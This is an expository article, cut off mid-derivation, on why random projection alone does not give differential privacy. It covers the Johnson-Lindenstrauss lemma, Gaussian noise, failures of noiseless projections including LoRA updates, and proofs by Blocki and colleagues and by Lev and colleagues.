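# Random projection and differential privacy: why projection alone gives no formal guarantee, and how the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is used in privacy proofs

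## What random projection and differential privacy each promise

Random projection shrinks a table of numbers by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers. Distances between data points stay almost unchanged, so clustering, regression and nearest-neighbour search still work on the smaller table and run faster. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing results computed from personal data. A procedure that meets it produces any given result with nearly the same probability whether or not any one person's data is included.

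Projection alone does not satisfy differential privacy for arbitrary data. The exceptions depend on which side of the table the matrix multiplies, who knows the matrix, and the data. Many people have hoped that projection would provide privacy as a by-product, because a projected table no longer shows any salary or diagnosis but keeps the distances an analyst needs. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) still proposes projection without added noise as a protection for language models that look up documents before answering.

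The data matrix X has one row for each of n people and d columns of attributes, such as age or blood pressure. The dimension after projection is k, and ‖v‖ is the Euclidean length of a vector v.

### The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma

William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published the result behind random projection in 1984. Privacy proofs often use the version in Blocki, Blum and colleagues (2012), in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform Itself Preserves Differential Privacy*, which has explicit constants. Pick an error η between 0 and 1/2, and draw a matrix M with k rows whose entries are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. (Blocki and colleagues write r for k.) Then for any fixed vector x,

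(1 − η)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Mx‖²/k ≤ (1 + η)‖x‖²

except with probability at most 2·exp(−η²k/8).

Each entry of Mx is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers, so it is itself normal, with mean 0 and variance ‖x‖². Its square therefore equals ‖x‖² on average, and the average of the k squared entries approaches ‖x‖² as k grows.

A bound on how well M preserves lengths also applies to distances, because Mx − My = M(x − y). Suppose we want every squared distance among 1,000 points to stay within 20% of its original value, with a total failure probability of at most 1%. There are 499,500 pairs, and each fails with probability at most 2·exp(−0.005k), since η²/8 = 0.04/8 = 0.005. The total failure probability is therefore at most 999,000·exp(−0.005k), which is below 0.01 when k ≥ 3,684. The distances themselves then stay within about 11%.

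The calculation doesn't depend on the original number of columns, so 3,684 dimensions are enough for a million columns as well as for ten thousand. Increasing the number of points from 1,000 to a million raises k only to 6,448. Greater precision has a larger effect, since halving η to 0.1 for the 1,000 points raises k to 14,736. All of these sizes are sufficient, but smaller ones may also work. The bound doesn't help with a table of 60 columns, though practitioners do project such tables and often get good results.

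The lemma applies to a fixed vector, meaning one chosen independently of the matrix M. This condition matters because any M with fewer rows than columns sends some nonzero vectors to exactly zero, and someone who has seen M can find them with routine linear algebra. The lemma guarantees only accuracy and does not limit what an observer of Mx can work out about x.

### Differential privacy

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives an example of the problem that differential privacy addresses. An employer who pays for health benefits may see how many employees are currently in cancer treatment. If that count rises by one on the day a new colleague starts work, the employer learns the colleague's diagnosis from the two totals.

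Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards institute NIST that a final version replaced in 2025, put the idea in plain words: the outcome will be about the same whether or not you contribute your data. The exact definition concerns a mechanism 𝓜, meaning a randomised procedure that takes a data set and returns an output. Call two data sets X and X′ neighbouring if they differ in one person's data. The mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every neighbouring pair and every set T of possible outputs,

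Pr[𝓜(X) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[𝓜(X′) ∈ T] + δ.

If a set of outputs has probability 10% without Alice's record, then at ε = 1 and a negligible δ, its probability with her record is between 3.7% and 27%, because the inequality holds in both directions. Steinke describes δ as a failure probability that should be small, for instance 10⁻⁶ or less, while ε may be around 1.

The differential privacy condition covers every pair of neighbouring data sets, including unrealistic ones. A mechanism that protects people in typical data but exposes them in one unusual data set does not satisfy the definition. Some guarantees are proved only for a restricted class of data sets, and they do not extend beyond it.

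They also differ about what a neighbour is:

- Lev, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *The Gaussian Mixing Mechanism*, remove one person's row, which they treat as replacing it with zeros.
- Hu, Düngler and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA and Privacy*, exchange one record for another.
- Blocki and colleagues let one row change by a vector of length at most 1, or, for data in the form of a network, let one edge change.
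- Kenthapadi, Mironov and colleagues (2012), in *Privacy via the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform*, change one yes-or-no attribute of one user.

The same ε and δ can therefore give different protection. Under the last of these choices, ε = 1 limits how much the output reveals about whether Alice has diabetes, even to someone who knows everything else about her. If ten of her attributes change at once, the same mechanism guarantees only ε = 10, with a larger δ.

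### Privacy loss and the limit on tests

For a single output y, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio of y's likelihood under one data set to its likelihood under a neighbouring one. If a published figure is twice as likely with Alice's record as without it, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the loss is zero, an observer learns nothing from y about which data set was used. The loss is infinite when y is possible under one data set and impossible under the other, in which case the observer knows which was used.

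(ε, δ)-differential privacy holds if the privacy loss is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Steinke also gives the exact condition, which is slightly weaker. It requires the average of max{0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)} to be at most δ, where Z is the privacy loss of a random output. An output whose loss is barely above ε adds almost nothing to that average.

The same guarantee can be put as a limit on detective work. An observer sees the output and must decide whether Alice's record was in the data. The true-positive rate is how often the observer says "present" when she was there, and the false-positive rate is how often the observer says so when she was not. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, every possible test obeys

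true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

*DIME* (2026), a paper on attacks against image generators, gives the one-step proof. Let T be the set of outputs for which the test returns "present". The two rates are the probabilities of T under the two data sets, so the inequality is the definition of differential privacy applied to T. The converse also holds, because any set of outputs can serve as a test. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) proved the equivalence in terms of false alarms and missed detections.

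An observer who wrongly accuses at most 1% of the people outside a dataset can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of the people in it at ε = 1, and 20% at ε = 3. At ε = 5 the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit. A companion bound, also given in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), still applies but allows 99.3%. A mechanism with a large ε can therefore satisfy the definition while guaranteeing almost no protection.

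The limit holds for an observer with unlimited computing power who already knows every other record. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, this observer's best test is to compute the privacy loss of the output and answer "present" when it exceeds some threshold.

### Sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

Most differentially private procedures add noise, and the amount depends on sensitivity, which is the largest change, in Euclidean length, that one person's data can make to the result. A count of patients has sensitivity 1. A sum of records, each first shortened to length at most 1, also has sensitivity 1 if neighbouring datasets differ by removing one record, and sensitivity 2 if they differ by replacing one.

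The Gaussian mechanism adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each number in the result before release. Its privacy loss has an unusually clean form. Write Δ for the sensitivity and ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). In the worst case the loss is itself normal, with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, and Steinke derives from this the smallest δ for any ε:

δ = Q((ε − ρ)/√(2ρ)) − e^ε · Q((ε + ρ)/√(2ρ)),

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal number exceeds z.

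For a count with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 3.73, and the privacy blog *Ted is writing things* gives the same figure. The loss then averages 0.036 and exceeds 1 in roughly 16 releases out of 100,000. That rate is higher than δ, but most of those losses exceed 1 only slightly, and the exact condition gives them little weight. An older textbook formula, σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, gives 4.84 for nearly the same guarantee, so a paper's noise level can depend on its choice of formula as well as its mechanism.

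Differential privacy is practical partly because its guarantee survives post-processing, which is any computation on a private output that doesn't use the original data again. A hospital can round its noisy count or publish it as a percentage without weakening the guarantee. Kenthapadi and colleagues rely on this property when they publish a noisy table once and let others compute as many distances from it as they like.

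Composition gives the combined privacy guarantee for several releases about the same people. Lecture notes from the University of Washington state its basic form, in which the ε's and δ's each add up. Two noisy counts that each satisfy (1, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy therefore together satisfy (2, 2·10⁻⁵). In the employer's case, the difference between the two counts has noise with a standard deviation of about 5.3, which easily hides a change of 1.

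Basic composition often overestimates the privacy loss from Gaussian noise. Independent losses add, so the total loss for 100 noisy counts has 100 times the mean and 100 times the variance of the loss for one. Keeping all 100 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ takes noise with a standard deviation of 37.3 per count, which is ten times what a single count needs rather than a hundred times. This square-root growth matters for projection, which releases k random combinations of the data at once.

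### Two ways to project a table

A matrix can multiply X from the left or from the right, and the literature calls both operations random projection.

| | Mixing projection (SX) | Record-by-record projection (XP) |
|---|---|---|
| Random matrix | S, with k rows and n columns | P, with d rows and k columns |
| Published table | k × d | n × k |
| One published row | a random weighted sum of all the people's rows | one person's record, shortened |
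| What roughly survives | inner products between attributes | distances between people |
| Typical use | regression, covariance | clustering, nearest neighbours |

With 10,000 patients and 50 attributes, a mixing projection SX to k = 500 yields 500 rows, none of which corresponds to a single patient. A record-by-record projection XP to k = 20 yields 10,000 rows, one for each patient. By the lemma, SX approximately preserves the lengths of columns and their combinations, and XP approximately preserves the lengths of rows and the distances between them.

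SX and XP have very different privacy properties. In SX, every published number combines data from everyone, so one person's contribution can be masked by the others' if there is enough other data. Lev and colleagues call this effect "mixing". In XP, Alice's data affect only Alice's row, so the other patients' data do not mask hers, and any protection has to come from the matrix P or from noise.

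### A secret matrix or a published one

The other assumption is that the matrix stays secret. Blocki and colleagues multiply the data by a random Gaussian matrix and publish only the product. The matrix's randomness then serves the same purpose as the added noise in the Gaussian mechanism. In *The Fast Mixing Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Lev, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) trace the use of Gaussian mixing for privacy to 2007 work by Zhou and colleagues, which measured privacy with information theory. Blocki and colleagues applied Gaussian mixing to differential privacy in 2012.

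Kenthapadi and colleagues instead add noise to the projected table XP and publish it along with P. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, by which a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. Since P has the same distribution whatever the data are, the differential privacy inequality has to hold with P known, and only the noise can make it hold.

The other two combinations also occur. Hu and colleagues analyse a relative of XP in which the matrix on the right stays secret, as a model of a popular method for adapting language models, and prove that without noise it is not differentially private when the data form a matrix. With SX and a published S, each published number gives a linear equation in the people's data with known coefficients. A theorem about one of these four cases does not carry over to the others, and papers do not always state in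 the title or abstract which case they treat.

### Why projection looked private

*Random Projection-based Multiplicative Data Perturbation for Privacy Preserving Distributed Data Mining* (Liu, Kargupta and Ryan, 2006) proposes projection as a way for organisations to pool sensitive data. Two data owners, Alice and Bob, agree on a secret random seed and generate the same matrix from it. Each projects their own data and sends only the result to a third party, who runs the analysis. The scheme uses SX or XP, depending on the task. (The paper calls SX "row-wise" projection because it reduces the number of rows.) The third party does not know the matrix, but Alice and Bob both do, so if Alice obtained Bob's projected table, she would already know the matrix used to produce it.

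The accuracy was good. Liu and colleagues took 10,000 records with two attributes from a census data set and projected them down to 3,000 rows. The inner product of the two columns had an average relative error of 1.8%, compared with about 10% at 100 rows. For clustering, they used XP to cut 600 control charts from 60 attributes to 10. The clusters contained 187, 25, 41, 34, 117 and 196 charts with the original data, and 182, 19, 65, 36, 108 and 190 with the projected data.

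Liu and colleagues based their case for privacy on counting equations. A projection to fewer numbers leaves fewer equations than unknowns, so infinitely many data sets fit any published table, and nobody can solve for the original. They argued that this holds even if the matrix is public. If the original has at least 2k − 1 rows, each unknown stays mixed with at least k − 1 others in any equation an observer can form. An observer who knows the matrix can still estimate each value, with an error that depends on the other values in the column. An observer who knows only the distribution of the matrix gets estimates near zero. They presented this as a reasonable level of protection and said they made their claims cautiously.

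The argument concerns whether an observer with no other information can recover exact values, while differential privacy limits how well an observer who already knows nearly everything can tell whether one record is present. Having more unknowns than equations gives little protection once the observer knows most of the unknowns. Kenthapadi and colleagues note that later researchers demonstrated concrete attacks on the 2006 method.

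## Why a projection without noise fails the definition

A projection can fail differential privacy even if nobody can recover a single value from it. It fails if an observer can tell apart even one pair of neighbouring data sets X and X′ too reliably. The clearest way to prove failure is to find a set T of outputs that has probability 1 under X and probability 0 under X′. The definition then requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which is false for every δ below 1, however large ε is. A guarantee with δ = 1 is worthless, since even a mechanism that publishes every raw record satisfies it.

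### When the matrix is public

Suppose a hospital publishes XP together with P, and an observer knows everything about the patients except whether Alice has diabetes. The observer computes Alice's shortened row twice, once for each answer, and checks which version matches the published one. The two versions differ by the row of P that belongs to the diabetes column. If k = 2 and that row is (0.3, −1.1), the versions differ by 0.3 in the first number and 1.1 in the second. The randomness of P gives no protection, because once P is public, the published table is a fixed function of the data.

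With a Gaussian P, the check works with probability 1, because a row of normal random numbers has probability 0 of being all zeros. With a matrix of random +1s and −1s, the check has a small chance of failing. Suppose Alice's two candidate records differ in both diabetes and insulin treatment, with "no" for both in one record and "yes" for both in the other. The two corresponding entries of P cancel in any one column with probability 1/2, and in all k columns with probability 2^−k, which is about one in a million for k = 20. The projection would then need a δ of at least 1 − 2^−20, which is no better in practice than δ = 1.

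A mixing projection with a public S exposes even more. The observer subtracts the other patients' known contributions from SX, leaving k copies of Alice's record, each multiplied by a known random number. Dividing one copy by its number recovers all her attributes.

### When a mixing matrix is secret

Keeping S secret prevents these calculations, which is enough for some data but not all. Lev and colleagues point to a table in which every row but one is zero. If Alice has the only non-zero row, each row of SX is her record multiplied by a random number. The observer doesn't know the random numbers but can see the ratios between her attributes. If she is 52 and her blood pressure is 130, the blood pressure entry is 2.5 times the age entry in every published row. If her row is also zero, SX is zero for any S. SX is therefore non-zero with probability 1 with Alice's record and probability 0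 without it.

The same thing happens in one column of a more realistic, full table. Suppose a table has 10,000 patients and 50 attributes, one of which records a rare disease that only Alice has. Every entry in the rare-disease column of SX is then Alice's random weight, because the other 9,999 patients contribute zero. The column is non-zero exactly when she is in the data. The other patients' records mask her age and blood pressure, but they cannot mask the disease because none of those patients has it.

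The failure is worse when a table has more columns than people. Suppose 500 patients have 20,000 laboratory measurements each, and Alice's record is not an exact weighted sum of the other 499. If she is left out, every row of SX is a weighted sum of those 499 records, but if she is included, no row is unless her random weight in it is exactly zero. An observer who knows the other records can therefore use linear algebra to tell whether she is in the table, even if every column has many non-zero entries.

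Blocki and colleagues describe a less obvious failure in network data. Their table has one column for each person and one row for each pair of people. The row has +1 in one person's column and −1 in the other's if the two are friends, and is all zeros if they aren't. Multiplying the table by a row of independent standard normal numbers gives one published number per person, which is the sum of one normal number, with a plus or minus sign, for each of that person's friendships. Someone with 200 friends gets a number with variance 200, and one more friendship raises the variance to 201, a change that is nearly impossible to notice.

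Blocki and colleagues show that the projection can reveal a single friendship even when everybody has many friends, because the published numbers are not independent of each other. Suppose two schools have no friendships between them, and we add up the published numbers of all the pupils in the first school. Each friendship's random number enters the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is exactly zero. If Alice, a pupil at the first school, makes one friend at the second, the total becomes plus or minus that friendship's random number, which is non-zero with probability 1.

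Rounding in a computer doesn't make the projection meet the definition. The total for the separate schools may come out as a tiny fraction instead of exactly zero, but one friendship between the schools typically changes it by about 1.

### When a record-by-record matrix is secret

Suppose XP is published with a secret Gaussian P. If Alice and Bob have identical records, their shortened rows are identical too, whatever P is. If Bob's record changes, the difference between the two shortened rows is the difference between the records multiplied by P. This is a row of k independent normal numbers with positive variance, so the shortened rows differ with probability 1. An observer can detect the change without knowing P by comparing the two published rows.

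If removing a person means replacing their row with zeros, every table fails, even one without a duplicate, because a row of zeros stays a row of zeros under any P.

A larger table does not make XP more private. Suppose the observer knows the records of 50 other patients in a table with 50 attributes, and none of those records is a weighted sum of the rest. The observer can then solve for P exactly from those records and their published projections, so this is equivalent to the case where P is public.

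### Outputs that never overlap

All these failures occur because multiplying by a matrix preserves exact linear relations, whatever its entries are. If a column is zero, its projection is zero. If the columns of a group of people add up to zero, so do their projections, and equal rows stay equal. The randomness of the matrix only determines which of the tables that satisfy the relation is the output.

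One person's data can break such a relation. Every output for X then satisfies the relation, while outputs for X′ violate it with probability 1, so the privacy loss is infinite for every output that occurs. Gaussian noise can move any result to any other, so adding it makes every output possible under both data sets and keeps the privacy loss at each one finite.

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma makes a broken relation easier to see, because the projection of a non-zero vector keeps most of its length and so is easy to distinguish from the projection of zero.

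### Projections of the form MV, and LoRA

Some projections multiply the data by a random matrix and then by its transpose. Hu and colleagues study the output MV, where V is a matrix with d rows computed from the data, M = ZZᵀ, and Z is a secret d × k Gaussian matrix. The output has the same dimensions as V, but its rank is at most k. On average M is a multiple of the identity matrix, so MV resembles V with random distortion. This raises the question of whether the distortion protects people as noise would.

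Their Proposition 2 rules this out when V has several columns. For a non-trivial computation V, there are neighbouring data sets and a set of outputs that has probability 1 under one and probability 0 under the other. The proof starts with a fixed M. MV and MV′ are equal only if every column of Z is perpendicular to every column of V − V′, and a Gaussian vector satisfies that with probability 0.

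This step alone doesn't separate the outputs, because the mechanism draws a new M each time, so a table that comes from V with one matrix might also come from V′ with another. Hu and colleagues attribute the separation to the symmetry of M. An observer can use this symmetry by multiplying the published table Y by Vᵀ. If Y = MV, the result is VᵀMV, which is always symmetric.

Let V be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and let V′ be the same except that its second column is (0.1, 1) instead of (0, 1). Let M have a and c on its diagonal and b in its other two entries. The output MV is M itself, so its top-right and bottom-left entries both equal b. In MV′ the bottom-left entry is still b, but the top-right entry is b + 0.1a. Since a is a sum of squares of normal numbers, it is positive with probability 1, so these two entries differ. The observer can therefore tell which data set produced the output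 by checking whether the two entries are equal.

The same test works whenever one column changes and at least one other column is non-zero. It fails if a person's data only multiply all of V by a common factor, because the product remains symmetric. It also fails if V is a single column, because VᵀMV is then one number and there is no symmetry to check. For a single column, Hu and colleagues prove a guarantee without noise, provided neighbouring data sets give vectors that point in similar directions.

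The result matters for LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to adapt a trained language model to new data. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. In GPT-2, a small language model, a frozen matrix may be 768 × 768, or 589,824 numbers. At rank 16, B and A together have 24,576 numbers. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B.

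Hu and colleagues derive the first training step. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix, and let η here be the step size. Because B starts at zero, the first step leaves A unchanged and sets B to −ηGAᵀ, so the weights change by −ηG(AᵀA). Anyone who has the weights from before and after the step can divide the change by −η to get G(AᵀA), which is the transpose of an output MV with V = Gᵀ and M = AᵀA. This division is post-processing, so if the first LoRA update were differentially private, the projection would be too. By Proposition 2, the projection is not differentially private, so the update isn't either.

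Strictly, the argument covers only a model published after one update. In later steps the gradients depend on A, so V is no longer fixed before the random matrix is drawn. For longer training, Hu and colleagues rely on a membership inference attack.

Malekmohammadi and Farnadi (2024), in *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching*, reach the opposite conclusion for LoRA with A frozen. In a version dated February 2026, they analyse GAᵀ, where G is now the sum of the gradients over all steps. They show that publishing GAᵀ while keeping A secret is private if the smallest eigenvalue of GGᵀ is large enough compared with the change one record can cause. The published weights, however, contain (GAᵀ)A. They treat the multiplication by A as post-processing and apply the same guarantee to the weights.

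That step is wrong. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* requires that, in post-processing, the second output not depend on the data once the first output is known. Here it does, because both outputs use the same secret A. In the 2 × 2 example, let R = ZᵀV be the first output. If V is the identity, then Z = Rᵀ and the second output is RᵀR. If the data gave V′ instead, the same R would lead to a different second output. The example also meets the eigenvalue condition, since Malekmohammadi and Farnadi require a ratio above 1 and the ratio here is about 3.2. Publishing R therefore has a finite guarantee, although publishing MV has none.

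### Why accurate distances conflict with privacy

The failures so far depend on projections being linear, but the underlying conflict applies to any method that reports distances too faithfully. Suppose a mechanism publishes something from which an observer can tell whether two records are identical or different, and the observer is wrong with probability at most β in either case. Let X contain two identical records, and let X′ be a neighbour in which one of them has changed. For the answer "identical", the true-positive rate is at least 1 − β and the false-positive rate at most β, so the limit that differential privacy sets on every test gives

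1 − β ≤ e^ε · β + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln((1 − β − δ)/β).

With δ = 10⁻⁵, the smallest possible ε grows as the observer's errors become rarer:

| Error rate β in each case | Smallest possible ε |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 |
| one in a million | 13.8 |

If a mechanism has ε = 1 and the same δ, the observer will be wrong at least 27% of the time in one of the two cases.

A purely multiplicative guarantee, such as "every squared distance stays within 20% of its true value", lets the observer run this test, because the estimated distance is zero exactly when the true distance is zero. If the guarantee fails with probability at most 1%, as in the earlier calculation for 1,000 points, then ε must be at least 4.6. If it never fails, no finite ε is possible. This holds for any method, not only projection. The conflict does not arise when the guarantee covers only data in which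 the relevant lengths are never close to zero, and on such data projection with a secret Gaussian matrix can be private without noise.

The formula also covers projections whose outputs overlap. Suppose one patient besides Alice has the rare disease. With a secret S and k = 500, the disease column of SX has 500 independent normal numbers, with variance 2 if Alice is in the data and variance 1 if she is not. An observer who averages their squares and compares the result with 1.39 guesses wrongly whether Alice is in the data less than once in a million times in either case. Although the column is never exactly zero, ε must still be above 13.8 for δ = 10⁻⁵.

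Other areas of private computation run into the same obstacle. A coreset is a small weighted set of points that gives nearly the same cost as a large data set for any proposed clustering. Ordinary coresets have a small percentage error. *Computational Hardness of Private Coreset* (2026) describes the first private ones, whose error also has an additive part that grows with the number of clusters and dimensions and shrinks as the data set includes more people. Some additive error is unavoidable because the cost is zero when every person's point is on a proposed cluster centre, and moving one person's point makes it positive.

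*Differentially Private Combinatorial Optimization* (2009) gives a stricter example. A vertex cover is a set of people in a network that includes at least one person from every friendship. Any differentially private algorithm with δ = 0 that publishes a vertex cover must include at least n − 1 of the n people, whatever the network. A set that left out both Alice and Bob would be impossible in the neighbouring network where they are friends, so its probability must be zero in the original network too. The paper avoids this problem by publishing an ordering of the people instead, with the rule that the earlier person in each friendship covers it. Any ordering gives a valid cover for every network, so no output is impossible.

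For distances, the solution is to allow an additive error. Blocki and colleagues' measure of accuracy lets an estimate miss by a fraction η of the true value plus a fixed amount τ. The inequality sets a minimum for τ. Suppose one person's record can change by a vector of length 1, so that a squared distance of 0 in X can become 1 in X′. With η = 0.2, the estimate is at most τ for X and at least 0.8 − τ for X′. If τ is below 0.4, these ranges don't overlap, and an observer can tell the data sets apart whenever the estimates are within their error limits. A mechanism whose estimates stay within those limits 99% of the time, with ε below 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁵, therefore needs a τ of at least 0.4. If one record can change by a vector of length 10, the minimum rises to 40.

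## When a secret Gaussian matrix is private without noise

Blocki and colleagues titled their 2012 paper *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform Itself Preserves Differential Privacy*. That claim holds for mixing projections SX, provided that S is a secret Gaussian matrix and the table contains enough data in every direction. In 2009, Shuheng Zhou, Katrina Ligett and Larry Wasserman had studied the same kind of compression in *Differential Privacy with Compression*, using a privacy standard inspired by differential privacy.

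### One column of ones

If a table has a single yes-or-no column in which m people have a 1 and everyone else has a 0, each published number is a sum of m independent standard normal numbers, so it is normal with mean 0 and variance m. If one more person has a 1, the variance is m + 1. An observer who knows everyone else's answer has to decide from k such numbers whether the variance is m or m + 1.

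When the data contain m ones, the privacy loss of a published number y is

½ ln(1 + 1/m) − y²/(2m(m + 1)),

and the losses of the k numbers add up. Since y² equals m on average, the total loss averages (k/2)·[ln(1 + 1/m) − 1/(m + 1)]. For k = 100:

| Ones in the column (m) | Average privacy loss | ε that is enough at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Typical error in an estimate of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 | 52 | 0.14 |
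| 10 | 0.22 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.37 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 0.000025 | 0.037 | 141 |

The first row is the rare disease example from the last section, with one patient besides Alice. With about 40 ones, the projection already satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

The projection hides one person because it blurs the count, as the last column of the table shows. An analyst can estimate m by averaging the squares of the k published numbers, and this estimate has a standard deviation of m√(2/k), or 141 people when m = 1,000. If the hospital instead added normal noise with a standard deviation of 141 to the true count, the Gaussian mechanism's average loss would be 1/(2 × 141²), which is also 0.000025. The projection therefore hides one person about as well as ordinary noise of the same size.

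For a simple count, adding Gaussian noise works better. The Gaussian mechanism reaches ε = 1 with an error of 3.73, whether the true count is 40 or 40,000. To estimate a count of 1,000 that accurately from a projection, the hospital would have to publish about 144,000 numbers. Blocki and colleagues also note that their bound for this toy example is worse than the one for added Gaussian noise. Their method is more useful for complex questions, such as the variance of a table in a direction that the analyst chooses later.

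The example also shows that the privacy comes only from the randomness of the rows, not from shrinking the data. One application in Blocki and colleagues' work answers a question about every possible group of people in a network. It needs k to be larger than the number of columns, so the "projection" makes the table bigger, and each extra row gives the observer more evidence.

### Several columns

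If X has d columns, each row of SX is a d-dimensional normal vector with mean zero and covariance XᵀX. The diagonal entries of XᵀX are the sums of squares of the columns, and the other entries are the inner products between columns. Removing Alice's record x changes the covariance to XᵀX − xxᵀ.

The comparison between these two distributions looks as if it should depend on the whole table, but it depends on a single number,

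h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

Statisticians call h the leverage of Alice's record. It is the largest share, between 0 and 1, that her record contributes to the data in any direction. In the column of ones, she supplies one of the m + 1 entries, so h = 1/(m + 1).

The calculation takes two steps. Removing x multiplies the determinant of the covariance by 1 − h, and it changes the inverse of the covariance only along the vector (XᵀX)⁻¹x. Putting these into the formula for the normal density gives the privacy loss of one published row when Alice is in the data:

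½ ln(1 − h) + ½ g² · h/(1 − h),

where g is a standard normal number. If h is small, the loss is small unless g is very large. If h = 1, the formula breaks down and the loss is infinite. The failures of secret mixing matrices in the last section are all of this kind. Alice supplied all the data in the rare-disease column, and a table with more columns than people gives every person with an independent record a direction of their own.

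A privacy guarantee has to cover every record that could be in the table, so the proofs replace h with a bound that doesn't depend on x. For a unit vector v, ‖Xv‖² measures how much data lies in the direction of v. Its minimum over all unit vectors is the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX, written λ_min. If every record has length at most C, then h ≤ C²/λ_min.

Large column totals don't guarantee a large λ_min. If 5,000 patients have both a diabetes diagnosis and an insulin prescription, 5,000 have neither, and Alice has only the diagnosis, both column totals are at least 5,000. But the difference between the columns comes entirely from Alice, so her h is 1. If she is one of 100 patients with only the diagnosis, her h falls to 0.01. In that second table λ_min is about 50, so with records of length 1 the bound gives 0.02. This is twice the true value because her record isn't exactly aligned with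 the eigenvector for λ_min.

When XᵀX is invertible, the leverages of all the people in a table add up to d. With 10,000 patients and 50 attributes, the average leverage is 0.005, so at least one patient has a leverage of 0.005 or more. It also follows that λ_min is at most nC²/d, which is 200C² here.

### The proof by Blocki and colleagues

Blocki and colleagues worked this out first for the friendship table from the last section, where neighbouring data sets differ in one friendship. The +1 and −1 in each row add up to zero, so the table never has any data in the all-ones direction. The published rows also add up to zero for every network, so this direction reveals nothing. The proof assumes that all the other eigenvalues of XᵀX are at least w.

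Let G be the network without the friendship and G′ the network with it. The proof compares the densities of one published row y under G and G′. Each direction of the comparison needs its own argument.

The density of any output y under G is at most e^(1/w) times its density under G′. The extra friendship in G′ adds data, so the normal distribution for G′ is wider, and the exponential part of the density is never larger under G than under G′. Only the determinants, which are products of eigenvalues, can make the density larger under G. The friendship raises the eigenvalues by at most 2 in total, and each of them is at least w, which gives the bound of e^(1/w). Because the bound holds for every y, this direction adds nothing to δ.

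For outputs that favour G′, the determinants help, but the exponential part has no upper limit because a large enough output in the right direction is much more likely under the wider distribution. The exponent is a product of two normally distributed numbers, each with a variance of at most about 4/w. Both are small with high probability, and δ covers the rare exceptions.

A single row is therefore (ε₀, δ₀)-differentially private. To cover k rows, the proof sets ε₀ = ε/√(4k ln(2/δ)) and δ₀ = δ/(2k) and applies a composition theorem under which the total loss grows roughly with √k. Working backwards gives the requirement

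w = √(32k ln(2/δ)) · ln(4k/δ)/ε.

For k = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, w is about 3,460. This condition is very demanding. The amount of data in the thinnest direction can't be much more than the smallest number of friends anyone has, so everybody would need well over 3,000 friends. The network also couldn't have any weakly connected groups.

Blocki and colleagues use the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma to prove accuracy in a few lines and to choose k = 8 ln(2/ν)/η² for a relative error η and a failure probability ν. The privacy proof uses only the normal density and composition, not the lemma. Both proofs depend on k, the number of rows, since a smaller η requires more rows and more rows require a larger w.

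For general tables, Blocki and colleagues let one record change by any vector of length at most 1, and the record itself may be long. Their condition then concerns singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀX. Every singular value has to be at least

w = 16√(k ln(2/δ)) · ln(16k/δ)/ε,

which is about 10,560 with the same k, ε and δ. That means a λ_min of about 110 million. (The tail inequality quoted in the paper is missing a factor of 2, but both formulas for w leave enough room for the theorems to hold.)

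Blocki and colleagues call the step from w to w² an artefact of how they compare eigenvalues, but part of it is real. For example, a table might have one column where Alice supplies all the data and another where Bob does, each with a sum of squares of 1,000. If Bob's record gains a 1 in Alice's column, the two published columns become slightly correlated, and the average loss for 100 rows is 100/(2 × 1,000) = 0.05. Removing a record of length 1 from a table with λ_min = 1,000 gives an average loss of at most about 0.000025 for 100 rows, so a small change to a long record is harder to hide than the presence of a short one.

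Whether a table is protected can depend on which tables count as its neighbours. Bob's small change is well hidden, but if Alice leaves the table, her column becomes exactly zero and the observer knows at once that she has left.

### A sharper bound

Lev and colleagues prove a simpler and much stronger result for the case where neighbouring data sets differ by one whole record. Their Lemma 1 also allows for added noise, which has the same effect on the bound as a larger λ_min. Without noise, it says the following. Let every record have length at most C, and let γ = λ_min/C² be greater than 1. Then publishing SX with k rows satisfies Rényi differential privacy with the bound

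φ(α) = (k/(2(α − 1))) · [α ln(1 − 1/γ) − ln(1 − α/γ)]

for every α between 1 and γ.

Rényi differential privacy limits an average instead of a worst case. Take the ratio of an output's likelihood under one data set to its likelihood under a neighbour, raise it to the power α, and average it over outputs from the neighbour. The logarithm of this average, divided by α − 1, is the Rényi divergence of order α, and φ(α) is an upper limit on it. A large α gives more weight to rare outputs that reveal a lot. To return to the usual definition, one picks δ and computes

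ε = φ(α) + ln(1 − 1/α) − ln(αδ)/(α − 1)

for whichever α gives the smallest result.

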